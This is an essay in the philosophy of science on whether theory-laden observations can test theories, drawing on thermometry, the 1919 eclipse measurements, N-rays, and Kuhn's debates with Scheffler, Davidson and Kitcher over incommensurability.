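Hacking's argument works because the two microscopes have so little in common. Two methods can each be independent of a theory without being independent of each other. Boyd's *Evidence Enriched* gives an example from the Dark Energy Survey, in which astronomers study why the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They combine several kinds of measurement, such as how galaxies cluster and how the gravity of nearby galaxies distorts the images of distant ones. But these measurements all trace the same matter and share some sources of error. If the astronomers analysed each one separately and then counted their agreement as confirmation, they could count a single error several times.

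Hacking concluded that we can test theories by observation because science is not unified. We use one set of assumptions, such as those about light, to study something that an unconnected set describes. This would be a problem for physicists who want a single theory of everything, because the theory would cover any instrument they used to test it. Roush imagines the worst case, a theory she calls Behemoth that bears on every statement about the world, and argues that even Behemoth could be tested fairly. In her view, the worry comes from confusing independence between facts with independence between our reasons for believing them. A theory of everything would explain why a thermometer works. But people could check the thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without having heard of the theory, and someone who rejected it would have the same reason to trust the readings.

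### Observations that rely on the theory they test

In *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory?* (1989), Franklin, Anderson and colleagues argued that theory-ladenness poses no problem when the theory of the apparatus is distinct from the theory of whatever it measures. Sometimes the two overlap, as when someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only because mercury expands when heated, so it depends on the hypothesis being tested. According to Franklin, the experimenter can still use it if she first calibrates it against a different kind of thermometer, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer, which gives the temperature from the pressure of the gas.

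Mercury thermometers do need checking, because mercury freezes at about −38 °F and shrinks as it freezes, which makes the reading too low. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the history of thermometers, quotes Johann Gmelin, who worked in Siberia between 1733 and 1743 and reported a temperature of −120 °F when his mercury had frozen. He thought his thermometer left no doubt about the temperature because he believed instruments don't share the illusions of the senses.

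But calibration also relies on theory. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water and comparing the reading with the mixture's calculated temperature. The notes from NYU quote John Dalton's objection that this was of little use until someone had settled whether water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Dalton was right that De Luc had assumed something about heat, but De Luc had not assumed that everything expands when heated, so his method could still help test that claim.

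Brown (1993) took the position stated in his title, *A Theory-Laden Observation Can Test The Theory*. A simple experiment with a single thermometer shows how this can happen. An experimenter puts a mercury thermometer in a flask of water at 0 °C and warms the flask gently. As the reading climbs from 0 to 4 °C, the water shrinks slightly. This refutes the hypothesis that everything expands when it gets hotter, even though the experimenter relied on that hypothesis to read the temperature.

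As long as only temperature affects their volumes, two substances that change in opposite directions refute the hypothesis whichever way the temperature went. If a defender of the hypothesis says that the thermometer can't be trusted and the water was really cooling, then the mercury expanded while it cooled, which also contradicts the hypothesis. The experimenter could not, however, use the same thermometer to test whether mercury itself expands when heated. The reading goes up exactly when the mercury expands, so mercury would appear to expand with heat even if it actually shrank.

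An experiment designed with the help of a theory can count against that theory, even when the theory is right. Around 1930 Neville Mott used Paul Dirac's theory of the electron to predict that when electrons bounce off heavy nuclei twice, the second bounce should show a difference of about 10 per cent between the forward and backward directions. According to Franklin, experimenters in the 1930s designed their apparatus to look for this difference. Apart from one physicist whose results turned out to be fraudulent, none of them found it. Their failure cast doubt on Dirac's theory until the early 1940s, when physicists discovered a fault in the experiments, corrected it and found the difference.

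Scientists may also need a theory to calculate one of the quantities that appear in it. Clark Glymour, in *Theory and Evidence* (1980), called this way of testing bootstrapping. The gas law is a simple example. For a sealed sample of gas,

PV = kT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature above absolute zero, and k a constant that depends on how much gas there is. The law doesn't give the value of k, so one set of readings can't test it. Suppose the gas has a pressure of 100 kilopascals in a volume of 2 litres at 300 kelvin. If the law is true,

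k = (100 × 2) / 300 = 0.667.

The experimenter now squeezes the gas into 1 litre and warms it to 360 kelvin. The law predicts a pressure of

P = (0.667 × 360) / 1 = 240 kilopascals.

She had to assume the law to calculate k, but this won't make the gauge show 240.

A rival theory might hold that temperature makes no difference, so that PV = c for some constant c. The first readings give c = 200, so the rival predicts a pressure of 200 kilopascals at 1 litre. A gauge reading of 240 would favour the gas law, 200 would favour the rival, and 300 would count against both. The experimenter used each theory to interpret the first set of readings, but this gave neither theory an advantage in the second.

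Glymour required that the test could have produced evidence against the hypothesis. Roush thinks this is necessary but not enough, because Glymour paid too little attention to where the support for the other assumptions comes from. Suppose the gauge shows 200, and a defender of the gas law answers that the gauge must be broken because the true pressure has to be 240. The test could produce evidence against the law, and it did, but the defender used the law to dismiss that evidence. To decide fairly whether the gauge is broken, someone would have to test it without relying on the law, for example by loading a piston with known weights.

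### When no result could have counted against the theory

If the experimenter had calculated a new k from the second set of readings, she would not have tested the gas law, because she could have made it fit any pressure by changing k. A pressure of 200 kilopascals, for example, would have given k = 0.556 instead of 0.667.

The design of an apparatus can have the same effect. In the early 1970s, physicists at what is now Fermilab planned an experiment with neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with anything. Most physicists then assumed that there were no weak neutral currents, interactions in which a neutrino strikes a particle and remains a neutrino. In the interactions they already knew, the neutrino turns into a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. According to Franklin, the team originally planned to record an event only if the detector registered a muon. Such an experiment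 would have found no neutral currents whether or not they existed. Theorists pointed out that a new theory by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam predicted neutral currents, and the team changed the design before running the experiment, which became one of those that discovered them.

With N-rays, the problem was the observers. In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that slightly brightened a small spark or a faintly glowing screen. He claimed that an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum. To find the lines of this spectrum, an observer in a dark room moved a thin glowing strip across it and noted where the strip looked brighter. Other French scientists reported seeing the rays, but many physicists elsewhere saw nothing, and some of Blondlot's supporters said those physicists' eyes weren't sensitive enough.

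The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and described what happened in a letter to *Nature* that September. He couldn't see any of the changes in brightness himself. While the spectrum was being measured, he removed the prism in the dark, and the lines were still reported in the same places. In another demonstration, a steel file was supposed to give off rays that helped an observer see a dimly lit object. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, and the observer continued to see the effect.

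Wood's test worked in the same way as Chadwick's in Vienna, and it did not depend on assuming that Blondlot was wrong. Blondlot believed that the prism produced the spectrum, so on his own theory the lines should have disappeared when Wood removed the prism.

According to a historical study cited by Bogen and Woodward (1988) in *Saving the Phenomena*, French nationalism and the recent discovery of several other kinds of radiation, such as X-rays, made it easy for competent people to believe in N-rays. The conditions also mattered, because Blondlot's observers, like the students who glimpsed the trick cards, had to judge something they could barely see. Brewer and Lambert, who also reviewed cases from the history of science, concluded that theory affects perception strongly only when the evidence is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge.

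### The eclipse of 1919

On 29 May 1919 two British teams photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised the expeditions. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to Príncipe, an island off the coast of West Africa, while Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil. They wanted to know how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. In Einstein's general theory of relativity, light that just grazes the Sun should bend through an angle of

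4GM / (c²R) = 1.75 arcseconds,

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, c is the speed of light, and an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. If light instead falls towards the Sun like any other fast-moving body under Newton's law, the angle is half as large, 0.87 arcseconds. It was also possible that the light would not bend at all.

To measure the bending, the astronomers compared the eclipse photographs with photographs of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was in another part of the sky. Bending pushes the image of a star away from the Sun. But anything that changes the scale of the photograph, such as a change of focus, also moves the images apart. If r is a star's distance from the Sun's centre, measured in solar radii, its total shift is roughly

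α / r + s × r,

where α is the bending at the Sun's edge and s is the change of scale. Bending shifts the nearest stars most, and a change of scale shifts the farthest stars most, so sharp images at several distances allow an astronomer to separate the two. The shifts were tiny. On the plates from the larger telescopes, an arcsecond was about a sixtieth of a millimetre.

The team at Sobral used two telescopes. The smaller, with a 4-inch lens, produced seven good plates. The larger, an astrographic telescope designed for mapping the sky, produced blurred images, and the team suspected that the Sun had heated the mirror that fed light into the telescope. At Príncipe, clouds left Eddington with only two usable plates, each showing five stars. Because he had so few stars, he took the scale of his plates from photographs of another part of the sky.

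Dyson, Eddington and Davidson published their results in 1920. They reported probable errors, meaning that the true value should be within that distance of the measured one about half the time, if nothing else has gone wrong. In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the Sobral plates with a modern machine.

| Plates | Published in 1920 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1979 (arcseconds) |
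|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch telescope | 1.98 ± 0.12 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Príncipe, astrographic telescope | 1.61 ± 0.30 | not remeasured |
| Sobral, astrographic telescope | 0.93, given little weight | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The 4-inch result of 1920 was about two probable errors above Einstein's prediction and more than nine above the Newtonian one. The Príncipe result was also closer to Einstein's figure than to the Newtonian one, but it was much less precise. The blurred plates from Sobral nearly matched the Newtonian figure. Dyson and his colleagues thought the gap between these plates and the others was too large to be a random error. They blamed the change of focus and based their conclusion on the other two sets.

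John Earman and Clark Glymour criticised this decision in *Relativity and Eclipses* (1980). Eddington admired Einstein's theory and expected it to succeed. The astronomers had no direct proof that the heated mirror had caused an error of the right size, and they kept the Príncipe plates, which were also poor. Eddington had presented the choice as between no bending, the Newtonian amount and Einstein's amount, so evidence against the first two automatically seemed to support Einstein. If the astronomers had discarded plates because they disagreed with Einstein's prediction, the result would have resembled Millikan's collection of oil drops.

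Daniel Kennefick replied in *Testing Relativity from the 1919 Eclipse* (2009) that it was not Eddington who discounted the Sobral plates. Dyson's staff analysed them at Greenwich, and Dyson was sceptical of Einstein's theory. The Sobral team had also noted, before anyone measured a deflection, that the focus had changed seriously and spoiled the images. They recorded this when they developed the first astrographic plates in the early hours of 30 May. Back at Greenwich they found that the deflection depended heavily on what they assumed about the scale. The plates gave about 0.9 arcseconds if the scale had changed, and about 1.5 if the heat had only blurred the images.

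This is a good reply to the charge that Eddington rigged the result, but it doesn't show that expectation played no part. The astronomers chose how much weight to give each set after they knew all three values, and we can't be sure they would have been as strict with blurred plates that gave 1.75. The 1979 measurements are stronger evidence that the choice was sound, because they gave 1.55 for the blurred plates, closer to Einstein's prediction than to the Newtonian one, though with a large error. The 1979 analysis wasn't blind, since everyone knew which answer to expect, but a machine that finds the centre of an image leaves less room for judgement than a person with a micrometer. Other photographs also soon supported the case for bending. William Campbell and Robert Trumpler of Lick Observatory photographed the eclipse of 1922 from Australia and found a bending of 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds.

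The formula used to analyse the plates didn't favour either prediction. It assumes that the bending is inversely proportional to the distance from the Sun's centre. Both predictions share this assumption and differ only in the value of α, which the astronomers estimated from the plates. Theory was most likely to bias the comparison when the astronomers decided which plates to trust.

### Data and phenomena

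The dispute over the Sobral plates was about what the positions of the images showed about light, not whether the images were there. Bogen and Woodward think philosophers have paid too much attention to what scientists observe and too little to this kind of inference. They distinguish data, such as marks on a photograph, from phenomena, the more stable and repeatable effects that scientists use data to detect. In their view, theories usually predict and explain phenomena, not data. For example, general relativity predicts how much the Sun bends light, but not where a spot will appear on a plate in Brazil after the Sun has warmed the mirror.

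Their main example is the melting point of lead, which is about 327.5 °C. Suppose someone melts four samples and records 327.2, 327.4, 327.6 and 327.8. The average is 327.5, which matches none of the readings. If s is the standard deviation of n readings, the standard error of the average is s/√n, which here is about 0.13 °C. A theory of how lead atoms hold together might explain why lead melts near 327.5 °C. It could not explain why the third reading was 327.6, because that reading also depends on the purity of the sample, the fit of the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed that melting had begun.

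A phenomenon should also be detectable in more than one way. Physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, found neutral currents by examining photographs of particle tracks in a tank of liquid. They thought that roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs showed evidence of the interaction. The American team used electronic detectors, and in its crucial run it interpreted 8 of about 330 records as evidence of the interaction. The two sets of data looked nothing alike. Bogen and Woodward say that if an effect appears in only one highly specialised set of data, scientists should suspect that the method has produced it. Scientists should have suspected this of N-rays early on.

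For Bogen and Woodward, as with brain scans, the question is whether the method is reliable, not whether anyone "really" sees the melting point. This weakens the sceptical argument, which relied heavily on examples about seeing. But theory still enters the inference from data to phenomena. Averaging readings works if the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. The heated mirror at Sobral could have shifted the images on every plate in the same way, and averaging more plates would not have removed that error. Someone had to use what they knew about mirrors and lenses to decide whether the scale had changed.

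### How rivals can use the same records

Boyd accepts that theory enters evidence at every stage, and she proposes that scientists record how it enters. A published figure is the last item in what she calls a line of evidence, which also includes the original data and every intermediate result. The line is enriched when it comes with information about how scientists collected the data and what they assumed at each step of the analysis. A scientist who rejects one of the assumptions can then go back to the last result that doesn't depend on it and redo the later steps using assumptions she accepts.

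The astronomers did roughly this in 1979. They could remeasure the images and calculate a new value because the observatory had kept the plates and an account of what went wrong at Sobral. If Dyson had left just the figure 0.93, they could only have accepted or rejected it. The Príncipe plates have disappeared, so nobody can remeasure them to recalculate the figure of 1.61.

Boyd also gives an older example. Chinese astronomers recorded "guest stars", "bushy stars" and "broom stars", categories that don't match the modern ones. Broom stars were comets with tails. Bushy stars were usually comets without a visible tail, and those that may have been new stars faded too quickly to be supernovae, which are exploding stars. Guest stars included supernovae, but more than twenty of them moved, as a comet would, so translating "guest star" as "supernova" would lead to mistakes. But the records often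 include positions, dates and movements, which modern astronomers can use without adopting the old categories. Historians used one record to work out that the supernova that appeared on 4 July 1054 remained visible until 6 April 1056. Astronomers can use these dates to test models of how the remains of supernovae develop.

A result can sometimes test a theory even if it relies on assumptions that conflict with that theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested whether the Earth's motion through a supposed medium called the ether affects the speed of light. Michelson analysed the apparatus with a simple theory of light rays that was formally inconsistent with the theory he was testing. The effect he was looking for depended on (v/c)², where v is the Earth's speed and c is the speed of light. Correcting the inconsistency would have changed only terms in (v/c)⁴. The Earth moves at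 about 30 kilometres per second, so (v/c)² is about one part in a hundred million, and (v/c)⁴ is a hundred million times smaller still. Boyd counts an assumption as harmless if replacing it with one that the tested theory allows would not change the verdict.

She thinks this is how the same evidence can test rival theories. Astronomers measure how fast stars and gas move at different distances from the centre of a galaxy, and the outer parts move faster than the visible matter can explain. Some physicists think galaxies contain unseen particles, and others think gravity works differently from what we thought. Each side can use its own theory to calculate from the measured speeds how many particles or what change in gravity would be required. Neither side has to accept the other's final figures.

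The proposal can't recover information that nobody recorded. If the team at Fermilab had kept its original design, later physicists would have known from the records that the detector didn't register events without a muon. They would have known not to cite the experiment as evidence against neutral currents, but they would have needed another experiment to find out whether neutral currents existed.

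A more serious difficulty is that enriched evidence can fail to rule out a theory. Boyd points out that results can disagree without contradicting each other once we attach their assumptions to them. In 1929 Edwin Hubble's measurements gave an expansion rate for the universe of roughly 500 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years). A figure based on data from the Planck satellite is 67.8 ± 0.9 in the same units. The universe can't be expanding at both rates, but "if Hubble's assumptions are right, the rate is 500" and "if Planck's assumptions are right, it is about 68" can both be true. A defender of almost any theory can therefore accept both statements and reject whichever assumptions are inconvenient. She can learn from the records which assumptions she would have to reject, but not whether she has a good reason to reject them. For that she needs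 other evidence, such as astronomers' discovery that Hubble had badly underestimated the distances to other galaxies.

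## Schiller and Kuhn on comparing rival theories

Boyd's proposal helps only if the two sides can consult a record they both accept, such as the dates and positions in the Chinese lists of guest stars. F. C. S. Schiller, writing in the 1900s, and Thomas Kuhn, writing in the 1960s, both argued that people's theories or purposes always affect what they take to be facts. (This similarity isn't evidence that Schiller influenced Kuhn.) If they are right, it isn't clear what record the two sides could consult. Yet neither man concluded that all claims are equally good.

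### Schiller: facts that used to be hypotheses

Schiller (1864–1937) taught philosophy at Oxford for most of his career. Porrovecchio (2006), in *F. C. S. Schiller and the Style of Pragmatic Humanism*, calls him the foremost British proponent of pragmatism, the view that ideas should be judged by what follows when people act on them. Schiller gives his account of facts in "The Making of Reality", an essay in his *Studies in Humanism* (1907).

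Schiller rejected the idea that a true belief mirrors a ready-made fact. He thought people begin with a guess or a hope, act on it and see what happens. If the guess keeps working, they stop treating it as a guess, so "the most vaporous hypothesis" can turn into the hardest fact. The path of Venus fits this description. Copernicus proposed that Venus circles the Sun, Galileo argued for it from the planet's phases, and later astronomers started from it as a fact.

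Purposes also affect which facts people find. Schiller says that our desires and interests must come before our discoveries and guide us to them, so our picture of the world depends on what we cared to look for.

Schiller doesn't think people can make up whatever facts they like. Wishing for a chair and finding one, he says, is a very different experience from wishing for a chair and building one. We say we discovered something when it behaves in ways we can't attribute to our own activity. Someone whose claim fails has made a mistake, not a reality, and has to withdraw the claim. Schiller also admits that an inquiry needs some accepted facts before it can start. But he thinks each of these facts came out of an earlier inquiry, which had its own starting facts, so we never reach one that nobody helped to make. This doesn't worry him, because people always begin from the situation they are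 in.

Observations that depend on theory can still be used to compare two theories, as long as they don't assume either one. A report that Venus looked like a crescent may rest on a long history of guesses about lenses, but it doesn't assume that Ptolemy or Copernicus was right.

### What "working" can settle

Schiller tests a claim by whether it works when someone acts on it, and one of his examples suggests how this test could decide between two rivals. He notes that throwing a pumice stone takes a different muscular adjustment from throwing a lump of lead. Suppose two people disagree about which of these a grey lump is. If it is pumice, the one who thinks it is lead will throw it much further than he meant to. As long as both people care where the lump lands, they don't need a neutral theory of matter to see that his claim worked badly.

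Schiller wants more than a single success from a scientific principle. He gives three reasons for assuming that the total amounts of matter and energy stay constant. Constant quantities are easier to calculate with than variable ones. Experiments can't completely prove the assumption, but they don't show discrepancies large enough to make it useless. And physicists apply it only to the aspects of the world they have managed to measure.

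He then discusses philosophers who extend the same idea to the whole universe and conclude that reality is complete and never really changes. He objects that their claim is hard to apply, hard to confirm, and at odds with our continual experience of change. A scientist might give these reasons, but Schiller adds that "every human motive" urges us to reject the claim, because it would make all our efforts pointless. That is a poor reason for preferring one hypothesis to another. An astronomer might hate the thought of living on a moving Earth, but that wouldn't make Tycho's system any better at predicting the sky. A follower of Schiller could drop this last reason and keep the others, but she would then have to explain which consequences count, because the test of whether a hypothesis works doesn't specify them.

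Schiller also thought we should act as if the facts were flexible enough for our purposes, since otherwise we might give up too soon. In his view, a failed attempt shows only that we can't get what we want in the way we tried. This would have been good advice for the physicists who spent the 1930s looking for Mott's 10 per cent difference with faulty experiments. But it would also have encouraged Blondlot's supporters to keep looking for N-rays after Wood had removed the prism. To rank two theories, we need to know when a run of failures has become much harder to explain on one than on the other.

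Whether a claim works also depends on what someone wants to do with it. A sailor who finds his position from the stars can treat the Earth as motionless, but an engineer sending a probe to Venus can't use Ptolemy's arrangement of the planets. Schiller accepted something similar for psychology in lecture notes from 1935, which Porrovecchio published in part in *Flowers in the Desert*. He wrote that our aims affect which descriptions of mental life we prefer, so there will probably always be many psychologies, comparable to different languages. Two psychologists with different aims may not have rival theories, but if they both want to predict which patients will recover, they can see whose predictions come true.

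Schiller thought logicians had made it harder to see how science actually advances. In a passage reprinted by Gaither and Cavazos-Gaither, in *Logic*, he complains that logicians have rearranged what scientists do to suit their own prejudices and replaced the order of discovery with an order of "proof". He draws the same contrast in the title of his 1917 essay for Singer and Osler's *Studies in the History and Method of Science*, "Scientific Discovery and Logical Proof".

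The logical empiricists and their successors took up the approach that Schiller disliked. Hempel's *Scientific Rationality* describes them as holding that philosophers can work out the rules and standards of science by logical analysis. Kuhn started from the history of science instead, and found that the two sides in a scientific revolution often lacked shared rules and other common ground as well.

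### What rivals may fail to share

Two theories are incommensurable if there is no shared language or standard into which both can be fully translated. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the word for several differences between rival camps, and these differences can occur together.

Supporters of rival theories may use the same words in different senses. Some people called Copernicus mad for saying that the Earth moved. Kuhn didn't think they were simply wrong, because part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays in its place, so a moving Earth sounded to them like a contradiction. The word "mass" also differs in meaning between theories. In Newton's physics mass is always conserved, while in Einstein's it can be converted into energy. Physicists often say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's when speeds are low. Kuhn objected that the equations they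 derive only look like Newton's, because "mass" in them still has Einstein's meaning.

The camps may also disagree about which problems a theory has to solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries expected a theory of motion to explain why bodies attract each other. Newton's theory described the attraction without explaining it, and after physicists accepted it, they stopped counting the question as part of science. General relativity later answered it. Similarly, chemists who believed in phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do: all metals contain phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry offered no such explanation, and his followers largely stopped asking for one. If one chemist counts this question and another doesn't, they will get different totals for the problems each theory has solved. Even chemists who agree on which questions to count may disagree about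 how much accuracy or simplicity should matter.

Kuhn thought that supporters of rival theories may see different things when they look at the same object. For example, an Aristotelian looking at a swinging stone saw a hindered fall, while Galileo saw a pendulum.

### Kuhn's question about two actual rivals

In chapter XII of the same book, Kuhn says that comparing rival theories by evidence makes very good sense, even though these gaps together seem to rule it out. He is explaining why one mismatch between a theory and an observation isn't enough to refute the theory. Every theory in history has fitted the facts only more or less, so if any mismatch were a reason for rejection, scientists would have to reject all their theories all the time. For the same reason, he sees no precise answer to how well a single theory fits the facts, but he thinks we can sensibly ask "which of two actual and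 competing theories fits the facts better". His example is Priestley and Lavoisier. Neither man's theory fitted all the observations, but few chemists took more than a decade to decide that Lavoisier's fitted better.

One of Lavoisier's experiments shows what a better fit might mean. He heated mercury in a closed volume of air for twelve days and collected 45 grains of the red powder that formed on its surface. When he heated the powder more strongly, he got back 41½ grains of mercury and seven or eight cubic inches of a gas in which candles burned brilliantly. According to Lavoisier, the mercury had taken up part of the air and then released it, and the missing 3½ grains were the gas. On the phlogiston theory, the powder is mercury without its phlogiston, so it must absorb phlogiston to become mercury again. The mercury should then weigh more than the powder, but it weighed less. A defender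 could answer that something heavier left the powder at the same time, or even that phlogiston has negative weight. Either answer makes the theory consistent with the result, but adds an assumption that Lavoisier did not need.

Kuhn allows us to judge which of two theories fits the facts better, but not to judge either one absolutely. Geologists compare the hardness of minerals in a similar way. If quartz scratches calcite and calcite never scratches quartz, quartz is harder, and nobody needs a number for the hardness of either. The scratch test requires both minerals, and similarly, two theories have to be tested against the same facts before we can ask which fits them better.

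Kuhn raised this difficulty himself in the next paragraph. He wrote that if the two camps shared the same problems, world and standards, they could settle the matter fairly routinely, perhaps by counting solved problems. But he added that these conditions are never completely met, and that the camps are always at least slightly at cross-purposes.

Much depends on the words "completely" and "slightly". Although Kuhn denied that scientists have a neutral language in which to state everything that two theories imply, he did not deny that they share a good deal of ordinary language. In an earlier chapter he says that after a revolution a scientist still looks at the same world and keeps most of his instruments and much of his vocabulary. For example, both defenders and opponents of phlogiston knew what "45 grains of red powder" meant.

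Kuhn also describes cases in which a result persuaded the other side. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel argued that light is a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, who disagreed, worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which Poisson thought was absurd. When the spot was found, French resistance to the wave theory quickly collapsed. Poisson had understood Fresnel's theory well enough to derive a prediction that Fresnel had missed, and both men could recognise a bright spot despite disagreeing about what light is.

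A calculation with Newton's and Einstein's different masses makes the same point. An electron moving at right angles to a magnetic field travels in a circle. If m is its mass, q the size of its charge, v its speed and B the strength of the field, the radius of the circle is

r = mv / (qB)

in Newton's physics, and

r = mv / (qB√(1 − v²/c²))

in Einstein's, where c is the speed of light. At low speeds the two formulas agree, so both sides can use slow electrons to find m/q. Now let the electron move at 0.8c, timed between two detectors. The square root is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so if Newton's formula gives a radius of 10 centimetres, Einstein's gives 16.7. The two physicists may never agree on what "mass" means, but they can both measure the circle with a ruler.

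### Scheffler: what makes them rivals?

In *Science and Subjectivity* (1967), the philosopher Israel Scheffler asked how two theories could compete at all if they belonged to different worlds and answered different questions by different standards. A theory of tides, for example, doesn't compete with a theory of grammar. Calling two theories rivals already puts them in some common frame, and Scheffler thought that this frame would supply grounds for judging between them.

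He also argued that critics of neutral observation had failed to distinguish the categories a theory gives scientists for sorting what they find from the expectations it gives them about how things will turn out. The categories don't guarantee that the expectations will come true. A librarian who decides to sort a delivery of books by the colour of their covers is sure to report colours, but she still has to open the boxes to learn how many are red.

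Scientists who mean different things by their words may still be talking about the same objects. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning, but both refer to Venus, so a report about one can contradict a report about the other. Scheffler thought that shared reference matters more than shared meaning for testing theories.

Kuhn accepted much of the point about categories. In *Reflections on My Critics* (1970) he wrote that scientists can't force nature into just any set of conceptual boxes, and that nature won't stay forever in any set they have built so far. To the charge that incommensurable theories couldn't be compared, he replied in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983) that his critics had misunderstood the word, which comes from geometry. If the side of a square is 1, its diagonal is √2, and no unit of length, however small, goes into both a whole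 number of times. But √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415, so the diagonal is longer, and anyone can calculate the difference as accurately as they need.

The analogy with the side and diagonal of a square answers the claim that "incommensurable" means "incomparable", but it is limited. Nobody doubts that the side and the diagonal, which are both lengths, belong on one scale, whereas the two camps may dispute whether one scale covers everything that matters about their theories. The analogy fits better when they are comparing a single kind of result, such as the size of a circle or the weight of a powder.

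Kuhn also pointed out that reference can change along with meaning. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun and the Moon as planets but not the Earth, while followers of Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun. "All planets circle the Earth" and "all planets circle the Sun" are therefore claims about different sets of bodies. This is a problem for anyone who thinks reference always stays fixed. But the two groups can avoid this mismatch by naming the bodies one at a time. Both used "Venus", for example, for the same light in the sky.

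### Davidson: how could we tell?

Donald Davidson attacked the idea from another direction in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He associated each conceptual scheme with a language, or with several languages that people can translate into one another. Two schemes would be completely different only if nobody could translate anything from one into the other. But Davidson asked what reason we would have to think that some creatures were speaking a language if we couldn't translate any of the noises they made. Saying that their sentences fit the evidence doesn't help, because that only means the sentences are true. He argued that we can't understand what makes a sentence in another language true without translating it into our own.

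Most of Kuhn's examples involve a partial failure of translation, and Davidson also had an argument about that. Suppose a ketch sails past in plain view and a friend remarks on the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) She may have misjudged the position of the mast, but if her eyesight is good, she more probably uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. We can't find out what she means without assuming that most of her beliefs are reasonable by our own standards. Once we have assumed that, we can describe any remaining difference as either a different concept or a different opinion, and nothing forces us to call it a different concept.

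Davidson also noticed that Kuhn explained very well, in modern English, what pre-revolutionary scientists thought. If the old ideas were untranslatable, it is hard to see how Kuhn could have written his books.

Kuhn replied in 1983 that Davidson had confused translating a language with learning one. A historian who reads old chemistry begins with passages that make no sense, guesses what the strange words mean, and tests the guesses on further passages until the text makes sense. She has then learned the old language, as a child might, but may still be unable to translate all of it into her own. Kuhn's example is the French adjective *doux*, which applies to honey, wool, a gentle slope and soup without enough salt. A translator can choose "sweet", "soft", "gentle" or "bland" to suit the sentence, but no single English word covers all these uses. An English speaker can still learn to use *doux*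 correctly. On this view, Kuhn's books teach readers some of Aristotle's and Priestley's vocabulary rather than translating their work.

The reply seems right, and it also explains how Poisson could reason within a theory he rejected. But it makes incommensurability much less alarming. If scientists can learn their rivals' language, they can find out what the rivals predict, though they may still be unable to state both theories in the same terms.

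### Putting phlogiston into modern words

Philip Kitcher tried to show that a modern chemist could do even this. In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), he argued that a scientific term can pick out its object in more than one way, and that it may refer to different things on different occasions. Priestley introduced "dephlogisticated air" to mean air with the phlogiston removed. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so in this sense the phrase refers to nothing. But Priestley also used it for the gas he had made by heating the red powder of mercury and had then breathed, and that gas was oxygen. A translator can decide what Priestley was referring to in each sentence by asking which reading best explains why he said it.

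Kuhn's summary of the method in 1983 gives these results for several of Priestley's expressions:

| Priestley's expression | What it refers to in modern terms |
|---|---|
| Dephlogisticated air | Oxygen, or air with extra oxygen in it |
| Phlogisticated air | Air without its oxygen |
| A is richer in phlogiston than B | A has a greater affinity for oxygen than B |
| Phlogiston, in some passages | Hydrogen |
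| Phlogiston, as what burning things give off | Nothing |

With these translations, a modern chemist can tell which of Priestley's statements were true. "Dephlogisticated air supports combustion better than common air" becomes a correct statement about oxygen. Later chemists dropped "Burning things give off phlogiston" because it doesn't translate into a statement about anything that exists.

Kuhn agreed that historians can often work out what Priestley's words referred to, and that they need to, but he denied that this amounts to translation. An experiment Priestley did in 1783 helps explain Kuhn's objection. Priestley enclosed calx of lead (lead oxide) with inflammable air (hydrogen) over water and heated the calx with a burning glass. The gas disappeared and the calx turned into lead. Priestley concluded that inflammable air was phlogiston and that the calx had absorbed it. In modern terms,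 the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water.

A translator who follows Kitcher would write "hydrogen" where Priestley says that the calx absorbed phlogiston, but would have no word for the phlogiston that Priestley says lead gives off as it burns. Priestley thought the same substance went into the metal and came out again, so someone who read only this translation couldn't see why he thought the experiment had taught him anything about burning. Kuhn argued that a good translation has to preserve such connections, and that here it can't, because "phlogiston" belongs to a small group of terms, including "principle" and "element", that chemists had to learn together.

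This is a fair complaint about a translation of Priestley's writings, but a much weaker objection to using Kitcher's method to compare the two theories. Both sides can describe what happened in the vessel as a gas vanishing and a calx turning into metal. They can also repeat the experiment with mercury in the trough instead of water. Drops of water then appear that nobody put there. A phlogiston chemist has to explain where they came from, and she can work on this without knowing which of her terms a twentieth-century philosopher would leave blank.

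### From different worlds to a few untranslatable words

Kuhn defended a narrower position against Davidson and Kitcher than the one he had seemed to hold in 1962. In his 1969 postscript to *Structure*, he already described the two camps as language communities that shared most of their everyday life and vocabulary, and whose members could learn, with difficulty, to translate for one another. By 1983 he was writing of "local incommensurability". On this view, most of the terms that two theories share keep the same meaning in both, and translation fails only for a small group of terms, which people usually have to learn together, and for the sentences that contain them. He said the remaining terms give the two sides enough common ground to discuss their differences and make the comparisons that matter for choosing a theory.

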